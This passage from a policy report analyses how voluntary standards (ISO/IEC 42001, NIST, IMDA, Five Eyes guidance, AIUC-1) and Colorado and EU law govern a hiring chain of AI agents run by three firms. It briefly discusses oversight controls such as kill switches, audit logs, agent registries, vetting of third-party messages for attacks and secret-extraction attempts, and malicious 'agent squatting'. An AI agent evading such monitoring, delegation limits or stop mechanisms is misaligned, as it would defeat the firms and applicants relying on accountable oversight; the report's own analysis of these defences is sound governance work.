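Anthony MacFarland goes further and maps delegation onto the standard's requirements. His paper considers AI systems that create sub-agents and give them parts of a task, and treats the risks as problems of authority and accountability. His proposed controls include limits on what an agent can delegate, authority it can never delegate, a check that an action is admissible before it happens, the ability to revoke authority, and records good enough for an audit. All would be useful in the recruiting example. But MacFarland's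 sub-agents belong to the same system as the agent that creates them, so one organisation can set the limits, revoke the authority and keep the records.

Buiting (2026) argues in a University of Groningen thesis, *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI*, that existing frameworks offer principles, risk controls and oversight, but are less developed in specifying, monitoring and revising what an agent has authority to do. To fill this gap, Buiting proposes a procedure in which a company defines the outer boundary of an agent's authority, decides how much to delegate within it, sets up monitoring and enforcement, and adjusts the authority over time. The company records each decision in a document with numbered versions.

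Buiting developed the design with CGI Netherlands, part of an IT services company, and practitioners there helped evaluate it. The results suggested that the structure was coherent but depended on organisational arrangements that were often only partly in place. Six people completed the questionnaire, so this is an early test of one design at one company. It still suggests that firms can struggle to govern delegated authority even when they control every agent involved. The thesis leaves authority across interacting agents to future research.

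The work on delegation inside one firm supports part of the case for the standard, since a company can use its AI management system to govern its own agents if it writes the delegation rules itself. Responsible AI Institute's *Are Today's Governance Frameworks Ready for Agentic AI?* argues that ISO/IEC 42001 does not define which decisions an agent may make, or how to manage delegation within or between systems. The institute sells help with such gaps, so it has a reason to emphasise them, but the text of the standard supports this claim.

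### Do three certificates add up?

Suppose all three firms are certified, each has its own agent in scope, and each has adopted every control in Annex A, which is more than the standard requires. Even if a different auditor visits each firm and finds nothing wrong, several questions about the chain could still be open.

The employer and the screening firm may disagree about who can approve B's use of C. The employer used its supplier process to approve the screening firm, and the screening firm used its own to approve the verification firm, so both satisfy A.10.3. The employer may believe the screening firm needs its consent before passing applicants' data to a subcontractor, while the screening firm considers the decision its own. An auditor who sees only one firm's documents can miss the disagreement. If B can choose between several verification agents while it works, the standard also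 leaves open whether a person must approve the choice.

Logs can conflict too. Suppose B's log has results for all 200 applicants, while C's has 199 results and one failed request. Each firm has kept a log while its agent was in use, as A.6.2.8 requires, but the control gives neither log priority. Firms may also keep their logs for different periods. If the verification firm deletes its logs after 30 days and an applicant complains after 60, the best evidence may be gone even though no firm broke its own policy.

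Only the verification firm can halt C directly. If the employer learns on day four that C is sending applicants' dates of birth to the wrong university, it can stop A, but C already has the data. It can also tell the screening firm to stop B and to ask the verification firm to stop C. The guidance on suppliers supports a demand for corrective action at each link, but sets no deadline. If the contract between the screening and verification firms allows five working days for a response, C will have finished the job by then.

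The applicants may hear nothing about this. Under A.8.4, each firm plans how to inform the users of its AI system. C's user is the screening firm, B's user is the employer, and A's users are the employer's recruiters. Each firm could follow its plan, and the news could reach the recruiters, without any plan requiring anyone to tell the applicants. A.8.4 does not create a duty to inform people who are not users, though a privacy law or a contract may, and the guidance has firms find out whether they have such obligations.

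The standard also doesn't require any firm to test the three agents together. Control A.6.2.4 requires each firm to define how it will verify and validate its AI system, and the guidance includes a plan to evaluate the whole system as well as its components. But the employer can treat B as an outside service, and the screening firm can do the same with C. Each firm could then test its own system without anyone discovering the two meanings of "verified".

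A demanding auditor might catch some of these problems. Clause 8.1 lets the auditor ask how the employer controls a service that depends on a subcontractor, and a poor answer could count as a failure to conform. But the auditor would be checking whether the employer's answer is adequate, and the standard does not require anyone to compare it with the screening firm's answer.

The employer could settle all these questions with its supplier, and A.10.2 gives it a good reason to try. ISO/IEC 42001 permits such answers, but it does not supply them or require one firm's answers to match another's. Three certificates are still better evidence than none, because firms that keep logs, assess risks and know their suppliers have a basis for an agreement.

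### What SC 42 is working on

ISO/IEC 42001 was still in its first edition in 2026. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists a European adoption from that year, SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, based on the 2023 text. Organisations newly adopting the standard therefore get requirements that predate most commercial use of agents.

SC 42 has been developing other standards that could help with parts of the problem. The most relevant is ISO/IEC 24970, on logging. At its October 2024 meeting, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) approved a scope for this standard that includes requirements and guidance on an information model for recording events in AI systems. If A, B and C all used the same model, investigators could combine their logs more easily, but they would still need a shared reference for each job and a rule for resolving conflicts.

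In April 2023 the subcommittee also agreed to launch a ballot on guidance for human oversight of AI systems. In April 2026 it was due to discuss a proposal from Singapore for ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes this as the first international standard of its kind, covering benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. A common test method could help the employer compare suppliers' agents, but it would not by itself require three suppliers to test their agents together.

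None of these projects is specifically about agents. The highlights of the parent committee's May 2026 meeting do not mention a project on agents either, though they include plans for the metaverse and for computers modelled on the brain (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). This is only weak evidence that SC 42 has no such project, because highlights leave out much of what the subcommittees do. The parent committee also planned a summer 2026 survey on future standards, which could have produced proposals on agents.

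*AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, recommends that security standards for multi-agent systems start with the governance of single agents, while considering unforeseen interactions early. It presents ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to organise how people and machines govern AI together. For trust between agents, it suggests other tools, such as decentralised identity, in which no single authority issues all credentials. On this view, ISO/IEC 42001 is a foundation for governing a chain of agents, but other standards would have to cover the relationships between the firms.

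One ISO proposal has agents in its title, but it comes from the blockchain committee, TC 307. ISO's August list of new work items (ISO, 2026) includes a "Governance Framework for Managing Agent Trustworthiness", with a ballot due to close on 30 October 2026. The title does not make clear whether the framework would cover agents from different organisations. SC 42 could follow the project closely, since ISO lists the two committees as having access to each other's documents. If members approve the proposal, its 36-month development track means the standard might not appear until late 2029.

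## Do newer frameworks written for AI agents reach further?

A company that needs rules for its agents before 2029 can turn to several other voluntary frameworks. Some deal directly with agents that pass work to other agents, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not. They give a company more steps to take at a hand-off, though most of their advice concerns the company's own side of it.

### The intended readers

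The oldest is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. A company that follows it has policies for risks from third-party software and data, monitors third-party AI resources, and has a contingency plan for failures in high-risk ones. The employer in the recruiting example could apply all this to B, but only by treating B as a product it buys. NIST wrote the framework before language-model agents were in wide commercial use, and it has no separate rules for delegation between agents.

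NIST has started to adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI agents. It is doing this through overlays, which adjust the controls to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed use cases, including multi-agent systems. (An executive order of September 2026 requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".) As of 20 October 2026, the project page had an outline for predictive AI but no draft for multi-agent systems. ExecutiveGov, a news site, reported that the project's 2025 concept paper covers multi-agent AI "within an organization", so the finished overlay may not cover agents from different firms. NIST's work on agent identity and standards is a separate programme.

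Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its framework for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The country's digital ministry (MDDI) announced it in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The May 2026 version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

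The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. It is written for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, and includes separate advice for developers, vendors and operators of agents. The agencies are more cautious than IMDA and advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An employer that took this literally might not let A handle applicants' personal details at all.

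The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched the AIUC-1 certification standard in 2025. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* says it is positioned as a "SOC 2 for AI agents", after the audit reports that software vendors show customers as evidence of their security. A vendor gets the certificate, and its customers decide how much weight to give it. BSI audits the operational controls, assessing the vendor's own governance, policies and processes. The certification also includes adversarial testing, so it should give a buyer more evidence about an agent's behaviour than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does.

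### Rules for passing on authority

IMDA recommends that an agent's authority generally be "scoped, time- or session-bound, non-transferable". It also advises that people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have, and that the organisation should record each delegation clearly. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have trouble with agents that act for several people or create sub-agents.

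In one of its case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, places strict versions of such limits on the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use, which expenses it can accept and the maximum bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never receives salaries or bank details, because the hardware processes them separately. These controls are much stronger than an instruction in a prompt, but Terminal 3 itself issues the credential, deploys the agent and provides the hardware. A screening firm would have to persuade the verification firm to accept a similar arrangement for C.

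The Five Eyes agencies allow for authority to be passed on further. They advise organisations to prohibit agents from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". The more sensible reading is that every delegation needs approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom, though the wording could also mean that an unapproved delegation is acceptable if it expires and leaves a record. In the recruiting example, B's permission for C to use the applicants' data would lapse after six days, and the record would lead back to A's original request.

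The employer and the screening firm could find it harder to agree on who can approve B's use of C if they follow different guidance. An employer that follows IMDA would regard the authority it gave B as non-transferable. A screening firm that follows the Five Eyes guidance could have its own manager approve and record the sub-delegation and set an expiry time. Neither document specifies whose rule applies when the two organisations disagree.

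### When another firm runs the agent

The frameworks do recognise that some agents are outside the reader's control. IMDA warns of the same difficulty with testing across organisations that Reid and colleagues describe, and lists an agent "provided or operated by an external party" as a risk factor.

IMDA advises companies to negotiate with the external party or expose less to it. A company should clarify in its contract who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. It should require disclosures about what the outside agent can do and how it handles data, and look for features such as a separate identity token for each agent and logs of tool use. If these are missing, the company should consider another supplier or narrow the task, for instance by withholding sensitive data. The employer could use this advice with the screening firm, but it would be less useful with the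 verification firm, because the employer has no contract with that firm.

Another IMDA case study describes what a company can do on its own. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents with wide access to company information. When it built its first agent for outsiders, it gave that agent a separate memory of curated data. Employees also vet messages from third parties before the agent receives them, to remove attacks and attempts to extract secrets. These precautions do not depend on the outsider's cooperation, so they would work against a hostile counterparty. But vetting every message by hand would be slow for B, which has to exchange data on hundreds of applicants. Stability Solutions also expects to drop this step as the agent improves.

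The Five Eyes agencies treat outside agents mainly as components to vet. They warn about "agent squatting", where an attacker publishes a malicious agent under a name that resembles a legitimate one. Their advice on identity goes further than IMDA's, because they say an organisation should keep a trusted registry of agents and "deny access for any agent or cryptographic key" missing from it. If the verification firm did this, B could not deal with C until somebody registered B, which would give the two firms a reason to agree on who B was and which company answered for it.

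The agencies also recommend mutual transport layer security, in which both agents prove their identity when they connect. They want it to ensure non-repudiation, so that neither side can later deny what it sent. The protocol alone does not achieve this, because both sides protect their messages with shared keys once connected, and a stored message does not prove to an outsider which of them wrote it. The agencies separately recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised commands, which would be better evidence in a dispute between B's firm and C's.

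AIUC-1 also covers some dealings with third parties. CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026* reports that an update in April 2026 added or changed 14 requirements and 23 controls. It also reports that reviews increasingly check for approved interfaces, verified identities, logged actions and monitored third parties. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists due diligence on "foundation and upstream model providers", the companies that supply the model behind an agent. That would help the screening firm check who built B's model, but C is a different kind of supplier.

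AIUC recognises the wider problem. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, it agreed with the board's list of risks, including multi-agent interactions, dependence on common providers and correlated behaviour. Agreeing that these risks exist does not certify that a vendor controls them, and these accounts of AIUC-1 do not establish how an auditor would treat a sub-delegation from B to C.

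### Records, stops and incidents

The Five Eyes agencies come closest to a logging rule for the whole chain. They recommend "unified audit logs for all inter-agent interactions", which, read literally, would include the messages between A and B and between B and C. This could solve much of the attribution problem, but the three companies would first have to decide who keeps the log and who can read it, and the agencies do not assign that job to anyone. IMDA recommends tracing interactions between agents and protecting the records from deletion, but it presents this as part of an organisation's own monitoring. According to Open Cybersecurity's summary, AIUC-1 requires logs to capture inputs, outputs and metadata in tamper-evident storage, where any later change would show.

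All the frameworks expect an organisation to be able to stop its own agents. NIST's framework includes mechanisms to deactivate an AI system that performs in unintended ways. IMDA recommends pausing an agent until a person has assessed a serious alert, and refusing an action by default if the human supervisor is unreachable. The Five Eyes agencies want agents to "stop and escalate issues to human reviewers" when uncertain. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, which covers the January 2026 version of AIUC-1, also includes human intervention.

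These stops are useful inside a firm but can cause confusion outside it. Suppose C finds two graduates with the same name and stops to ask its own firm's reviewer. B receives no answer and cannot tell whether C has failed, is waiting for a person or is just slow. If B then sends the request to another verification agent, it discloses the applicant's data to another company and may have to pay twice. A message explaining the pause would prevent this, but the two firms would have to agree that C should send one.

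The NIST framework goes further than ISO/IEC 42001's plan for telling users about incidents. Organisations that follow it communicate incidents and errors to relevant parties, including affected communities, which could include the 200 applicants. The Five Eyes agencies recommend testing incident response procedures and sharing "actionable intelligence with trusted partners". This would help other organisations recognise an attack, but the three firms would still need to agree how to investigate a failure together. AIUC-1 requires failure plans, which include notification procedures, according to Open Cybersecurity. CompliancePoint adds that the plans for harmful and false outputs name accountable owners and provide for "third-party support as needed".

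The table compares what each framework offers at a hand-off between firms.

| | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Singapore framework | Five Eyes guidance | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity of a counterparty agent** | No rule specific to agents | Verifiable identity for own agents; identity tokens sought from suppliers | Mutual authentication; no access for unregistered agents | Verified identities |
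| **Limits on sub-delegation** | No rule specific to agents | Authority generally non-transferable | Approval, expiry time and recorded chain of grants | Approved interfaces, which limit an agent's connections |
| **Joint logging** | Monitoring of third-party resources, but no joint log | Own trace of interactions; logs sought from suppliers | Unified log of interactions, but no named keeper | Tamper-evident logs |
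| **Power to halt** | Organisation deactivates its own system | Organisation pauses or terminates its own agent | Own agent stops and escalates when uncertain | Human intervention |
| **Joint incident response** | Notice to relevant parties and affected communities, but no joint procedure | Own response; human contact point for users | Own response plan; intelligence shared with partners | Failure plans with notification and outside support |

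### How far past the edge do they go?

These frameworks extend in some ways beyond the organisation that adopts them. IMDA and the Five Eyes agencies both discuss outside agents, and some of their measures affect a counterparty directly. For example, an unregistered agent gets no access, and a supplier that wants the employer's business may have to disclose how its agent handles data. IMDA also recommends that organisations tell users when they are dealing with an agent and name a person to contact if it malfunctions. AIUC-1 similarly requires an agent to answer directly when someone asks whether it is an AI. This would help the buyer whose assistant contacts three car dealerships, if the dealers had adopted the standard.

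The claim is much stronger for duties. Each framework addresses organisations that have chosen to follow it, and none creates an obligation for a counterparty that has not. An organisation can refuse to deal with a stranger's agent, but it gains no new power over that agent. Organisations that other parties' agents contact also have to defend themselves. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised providers of online services to consider that AI agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities "at speed and scale". The operators of those agents may never have agreed to any of these frameworks.

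Wide adoption of the Five Eyes guidance could still achieve a lot, even though it binds no one. If the employer, the screening firm and the verification firm all followed it, each would authenticate the others' agents, put time limits on delegated authority and keep records. They would then have far more evidence for investigating a failure than if they held only ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. But the guidance leaves technical choices open. For identity alone, the agencies accept managed identity services, decentralised identifiers or public key infrastructure, in which trusted authorities issue digital certificates. If the screening firm chose decentralised identifiers and the verification firm chose certificates, C could not check B's identity until the two firms agreed on a single method.

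## Do the Colorado and EU laws cover a chain of agents run by different firms?

A statute, unlike a voluntary framework, can bind a firm that never agreed to it, so one law could in principle cover the employer, the screening firm and the verification firm. Colorado and the European Union have both passed laws on AI that affects hiring. Both laws assign duties to companies by role, but it is often unclear which role a firm has when its agent carries out one step of another firm's decision.

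Colorado has passed two laws on the subject. The better-known Colorado AI Act (the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, 2024) was originally due to start on 1 February 2026 but never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

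### What the 2024 Act would have required

The 2024 Act addressed algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact based on age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. It covered high-risk systems, defined as AI systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. A substantial factor had to come from an AI system, help in making the decision and be capable of changing the result.

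Under the Act, a developer was a firm that built or substantially modified an AI system, and a deployer was a firm that used a high-risk one. Both owed consumers reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. A firm that met the Act's other requirements would be presumed to have taken this care unless the state's Attorney General proved otherwise.

Deployers' main duty was to run a risk management programme with regular reviews. They had to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system at least once a year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment covered the system's purpose, data and outputs, its risks of discrimination, and how the deployer would monitor it. Some deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from these duties. All deployers had to tell people about the system before the decision. After an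 adverse decision, they had to give reasons, let the person correct wrong data and allow an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

The Act also gave firms legal credit for following recognised standards. A firm's risk programme had to be reasonable in light of any one of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A firm had a separate defence if it discovered and fixed its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and complied with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework. Under both provisions, firms got credit only for their own management, so the three firms in the recruiting example could each have used the defence without anybody having assessed the chain.

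### What replaced it

The 2026 Act drops the duty of care, the risk programme and the impact assessments. It does not mention NIST or ISO/IEC 42001, so a certificate no longer earns a firm any credit under the Act, though it may still help the firm keep its records in order.

The new law covers automated decision-making technology, which it defines as technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The main duties apply when this output "materially influences" a consequential decision. To meet that test, the output must both be more than a minimal factor in the decision and affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking, recommending or classifying. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

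A deployer of such technology has four main duties:

- **Notice.** Before using the technology, it must tell people clearly that it does so. A prominent public notice near the point of interaction is enough.
- **Records.** It must keep the records it needs to show compliance for at least three years after the decision.
- **Explanation.** Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. It must also offer a simple way to request further details.
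- **Human review.** If the person asks, it must explain how to correct inaccurate data and, as far as commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer needs training and the authority to override the decision, and must look at relevant primary evidence instead of defaulting to the system's output.

Developers must give deployers information about the technology's intended uses, training data and known limitations, along with instructions for monitoring and human review. They must also notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time.

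Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a firm usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins, but the Attorney General can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The Act gives individuals no new right to sue, though it leaves their rights under discrimination law intact.

### The rules and the lawsuit

The new Act's effect depends partly on rules from the Attorney General, who must adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027 and may adopt rules on what "materially influence" means. 葉 (2026) reported in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that a first draft in August offered a low and a high threshold for what counts as a more-than-minimal factor. The Attorney General issued an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

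The interim draft includes a presumption about when technology materially influences a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for the presumption to be narrowed to match the statute. Crenshaw also objected that the Attorney General's promise to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" does not bind future enforcement, and expected the final rules only shortly before the start date. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from several industries also complained about the tight timetable. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two consumer groups in asking for stronger rules.

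The AI developer xAI filed the lawsuit in federal court in April 2026, challenging the 2024 Act. The US Department of Justice intervened in support of xAI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the case could delay the new Act as well. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the litigation was continuing and that enforcement was suspended, although nobody could yet have enforced the new Act because it had not started. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the start date, so firms have good reason to prepare for it.

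### Who is the developer, and who is the deployer?

In the original example, recruiters read B's report before they choose whom to interview. Suppose instead that B turns its checks into a score out of 100 for each applicant, and A automatically rejects anybody below 60. When C checks the applicant who graduated under a different surname, it finds no record and returns "not verified", B gives her 45, and A rejects her. She lives in Colorado, all three firms do business there, and each firm built its own agent.

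The table gives the most natural reading of each firm's role.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer (A)** | Developer and deployer | Deployer |
| **Screening firm (B)** | Developer and deployer | Developer; possibly also deployer |
| **Verification firm (C)** | Developer and deployer, unless C performs only a "narrow procedural task" | Developer of a component, if it knows about the use; possibly also deployer |

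The employer's position is the clearest. It used A to reject a job applicant, so it is a deployer under both Acts. The 2026 Act exempts it from the developer role because it built A only for internal use. Under the same Act, using automated technology in a decision is no defence to liability under other laws, so the employer cannot defend against a discrimination claim by blaming its software.

The 2024 Act defined "deploy" broadly, as using a high-risk system, and the screening firm plainly used B to produce scores. Read literally, the Act would also have required the screening firm, and probably the verification firm, to notify the applicant and offer her an appeal, though only the employer could change the decision. The verification firm might not have had these duties, because the Act excluded systems intended for a narrow procedural task, apparently even when the result was decisive,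 and looking up a degree may well be such a task.

How the 2024 Act applied also depended on whether the mistake was discriminatory. A rule that treats a changed surname as a missing degree would probably affect women more than men, because more women change their names when they marry. The screening firm's impact assessment might have found this, but it only had to include what the firm reasonably knew or could obtain. Wrongly passing someone who shares a name with a real graduate would not obviously disadvantage any protected group.

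Under the 2026 Act, B's score almost certainly counts as a material influence, because it falls below A's cut-off and scoring is one of the Act's own examples. The screening firm offers B commercially, which makes it a developer. It is less clear whether the firm is also a deployer, because the Colorado General Assembly left "deploy" undefined this time. The firm runs B, but the employer makes the decision. A deployer's duties fit the employer much better, since only the employer can explain the rejection or appoint a reviewer who can reverse it. Treating the employer, rather than the screening firm, as the deployer therefore seems more sensible, though the text does not require it. The screening firm might also argue that it sells reports and does not make technology available.

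### How C might fall outside the new Act

C's "not verified" is a classification, and it lowered the applicant's score enough that she did not get the interview. The 2026 Act also treats a firm as a developer if it makes a component that it designed, marketed or contracted for use in covered technology. This appears to include the verification firm.

But the Act exempts a component's maker if somebody integrates the component into covered technology without the maker's "actual knowledge". B sends C only what C needs to check a degree, so if C also answers requests from landlords and universities, the verification firm may not know which requests concern jobs. Limiting the data this way protects applicants' privacy, but it also makes it easier for the firm to qualify for the exemption. The exemption probably would not apply here, because the verification firm has a contract with a company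 that screens job applicants. The maker of a lookup agent that B found on an open marketplace would have a stronger case.

The verification firm could also rely on an exclusion for technologies used in fraud prevention, including identity verification. Catching false degrees sounds like fraud prevention, but the wording leaves some doubt about whether the exclusion covers any such tool or only controls that state or federal law requires. Even if the exclusion applied to C, the employer's rejection would still be a decision about a job, and the employer would still have a deployer's duties for A.

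Both Acts apply to firms doing business in Colorado. If the verification firm is in Texas and its only customer is a Texas screening firm, it could argue that it does no business in Colorado, even though it checked a Colorado resident's degree.

### Where information stops along the chain

In one respect, the 2026 Act is weaker for a chain than the 2024 Act. The 2024 Act required developers to provide documentation to a deployer "or other developer", whereas the 2026 Act requires them to provide it only to deployers. If the employer is the only deployer, the verification firm has no duty under the Act to tell the screening firm about C's limitations. It might have to tell the employer instead, though the Act leaves some doubt about whether a component's maker owes documents to the deployer of the whole system. The verification firm also has no contract with the employer and may not know that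 the employer exists. If the screening firm is a deployer of C, it gets the documents, but it may then owe notices and explanations to applicants it has never dealt with.

Notice of updates can get lost in the same way. The screening firm must warn the employer about an update to B if it should expect the update to affect the scores. This improves on ISO/IEC 42001, which gives suppliers no general duty to announce such changes. A new model behind C could change B's scores just as much, but the screening firm can only warn the employer if the verification firm tells it about the change.

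The applicant may also get an incomplete account. She can ask for the technology's name, version and developer, and for the sources of the personal data, but the employer has to answer only to the extent that the developer has given it the necessary information. The employer could truthfully tell her about B's score without mentioning C, because nobody had told it which agent looked up her degree.

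Even so, the Act could work quite well for her. She can request a human review and send in her diploma and proof of her former name. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, so a recruiter can see that she has the degree and reverse the rejection without understanding how B or C works. This is probably the new Act's most useful protection for people at the end of a chain. But it lets the employer correct her case without telling the other two firms, and C will then make the same mistake with the next applicant who has changed her name.

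The pattern would not reliably appear in the records either. Developers and deployers must keep records for three years, but these only have to show that the firm complied with the Act, whose examples include version numbers and change logs. The verification firm could arguably still delete its log of individual lookups after 30 days.

In the original example, where recruiters make the final choice, the answer depends more on the Attorney General's rules. The Act excludes systems that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, unless they produce a score or classification that materially influences the outcome. A recruiter who glances at "not verified" and moves on to the next applicant has probably let C's classification decide, but the employer may say the recruiter decided independently. A presumption in the rules could determine which account the Attorney General starts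 from.

### The EU's roles and dates

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt report in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some types of system and to 2 August 2028 for others. The recruiting chain would therefore face none of them until December 2027 at the earliest.

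The EU AI Act distinguishes three main roles. A model provider supplies a general-purpose model, such as the language model inside an agent. A system provider supplies an AI system, which is usually an application with a specific purpose. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act also covers systems whose output people use in the EU, so a verification firm in Colorado could have duties if it served European employers.

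Most of the Act's demanding requirements, including those on risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, apply only to high-risk systems. For many agents, the classification depends on intended purpose, and the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk purpose. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that an agent that screens CVs or ranks candidates is high-risk however its provider describes the technology.

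General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their providers can't foresee every use. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

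Article 25 covers systems that pass between companies. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Under a 2026 amendment, when a company changes the purpose in this way, the original provider must cooperate by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

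### Does anybody see the whole chain?

Gardhouse and colleagues think this structure suits ordinary AI products better than agents. The Act attaches duties to a particular model or system, on the assumption that its boundaries and risks can be identified before it is sold. But an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools, permissions and environment it is given later. A company can make an agent much more dangerous by connecting it to a payment system, and if the agent's official purpose stays the same, this does not necessarily create extra duties.

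Their second objection is the many-hands problem, in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that none of them fully understands or controls it. The Act tries to solve this by giving each role its own duties and requiring providers to pass information downstream. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a deployer can't manage a risk if the information arrives late or lacks detail, or if the deployer has no technical means to monitor or override the agent. Interactions between agents make this worse, because no single company can collect the information needed to understand them.

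Gardhouse and colleagues consider outside tools perhaps the hardest case. An agent may depend on a database or search service whose supplier is neither a model provider nor a system provider. The Act relies mainly on contracts to get information from such suppliers, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt this will be enough.

Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about the law's reach. Their April 2026 working paper draws on draft technical standards for the AI Act from JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. They argue that an agent's legal duties follow from what it does in deployment, whatever its internal design. The same kind of agent needs little more than transparency measures if it summarises meeting notes, but has to meet the full high-risk requirements if it screens CVs. A provider should therefore start by listing the agent's external actions,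 the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

This approach also draws on existing laws, above all the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Nannini and colleagues cite guidance from the Spanish data protection authority, under which an organisation remains responsible for the personal data its agent processes, however autonomous the agent is. The authority also advises against letting an agent handle untrusted input, access sensitive data and take action affecting people, all without human oversight. If applicants' files count as sensitive, A does all three when it reads applications and rejects people automatically. The employer would do better to give the final decision back to its recruiters.

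The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Nannini and colleagues make a good case that the AI Act applies to agents, and Gardhouse and colleagues accept that it does in principle. Gardhouse and colleagues mainly question whether the companies can carry out the duties, and an inventory by each provider does not settle that. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in ISO/IEC 42005, a standard for assessing an AI system's impact. When one agent delegates to others, the standard offers no method for including the people those other agents affect, so the first agent's assessment may omit them. The many-hands objection is strong if even the people who map the duties in detail lack a way to assess delegated work.

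An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not solve this either. Nannini and colleagues explain that a company is presumed to meet the AI Act's requirements only if it follows European standards officially listed for that purpose, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them.

### The same applicant in Europe

Suppose the example is the same, except that the employer and the applicant are in the EU and the high-risk duties are in force. A decides who gets an interview, so it is a high-risk system. The employer built A and uses it, so the employer is probably both provider and deployer. EU law has no obvious equivalent to Colorado's exemption for technology built for internal use, so the employer could have more duties in the EU than in Colorado.

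B scores job applicants, so it is high-risk as well, and the screening firm is its provider. The two laws may differ on who deploys B. Colorado's duties seem to fall on the employer, because it makes the decision. Under the AI Act's definition, the deployer seems to be the screening firm, because B runs under that firm's authority and the employer can't control it. The employer could still count as a second deployer if ordering a score amounts to using B. An employer that reused its Colorado analysis for the AI Act could easily misidentify the deployer.

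C's status depends on its intended purpose. If the verification firm markets C for checking job applicants, C is probably high-risk too, and the firm has a provider's duties. If the firm sells C as a general tool for confirming degrees, C may fall outside the high-risk category. The screening firm might then become C's provider under Article 25, because it gave C a high-risk purpose. In that case, the verification firm would have to explain how C can fail and let the screening firm test it, which might reveal the problem with changed surnames before any applicant lost an interview.

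There are two obstacles. First, it is debatable whether sending requests to another firm's agent changes that agent's purpose or only uses its output. Second, the verification firm could avoid the amended article's duty to cooperate by stating clearly that nobody should adapt C for high-risk uses. Either way, the employer would gain no direct right to test C.

The universities are even further removed. A change in a university's database can make C fail honest graduates, but the university is neither a model provider nor a system provider, and it may not know that agents use its records to reject people. Gardhouse and colleagues worry about this kind of tool supplier. A contract would help only if someone in the chain had one with the university.

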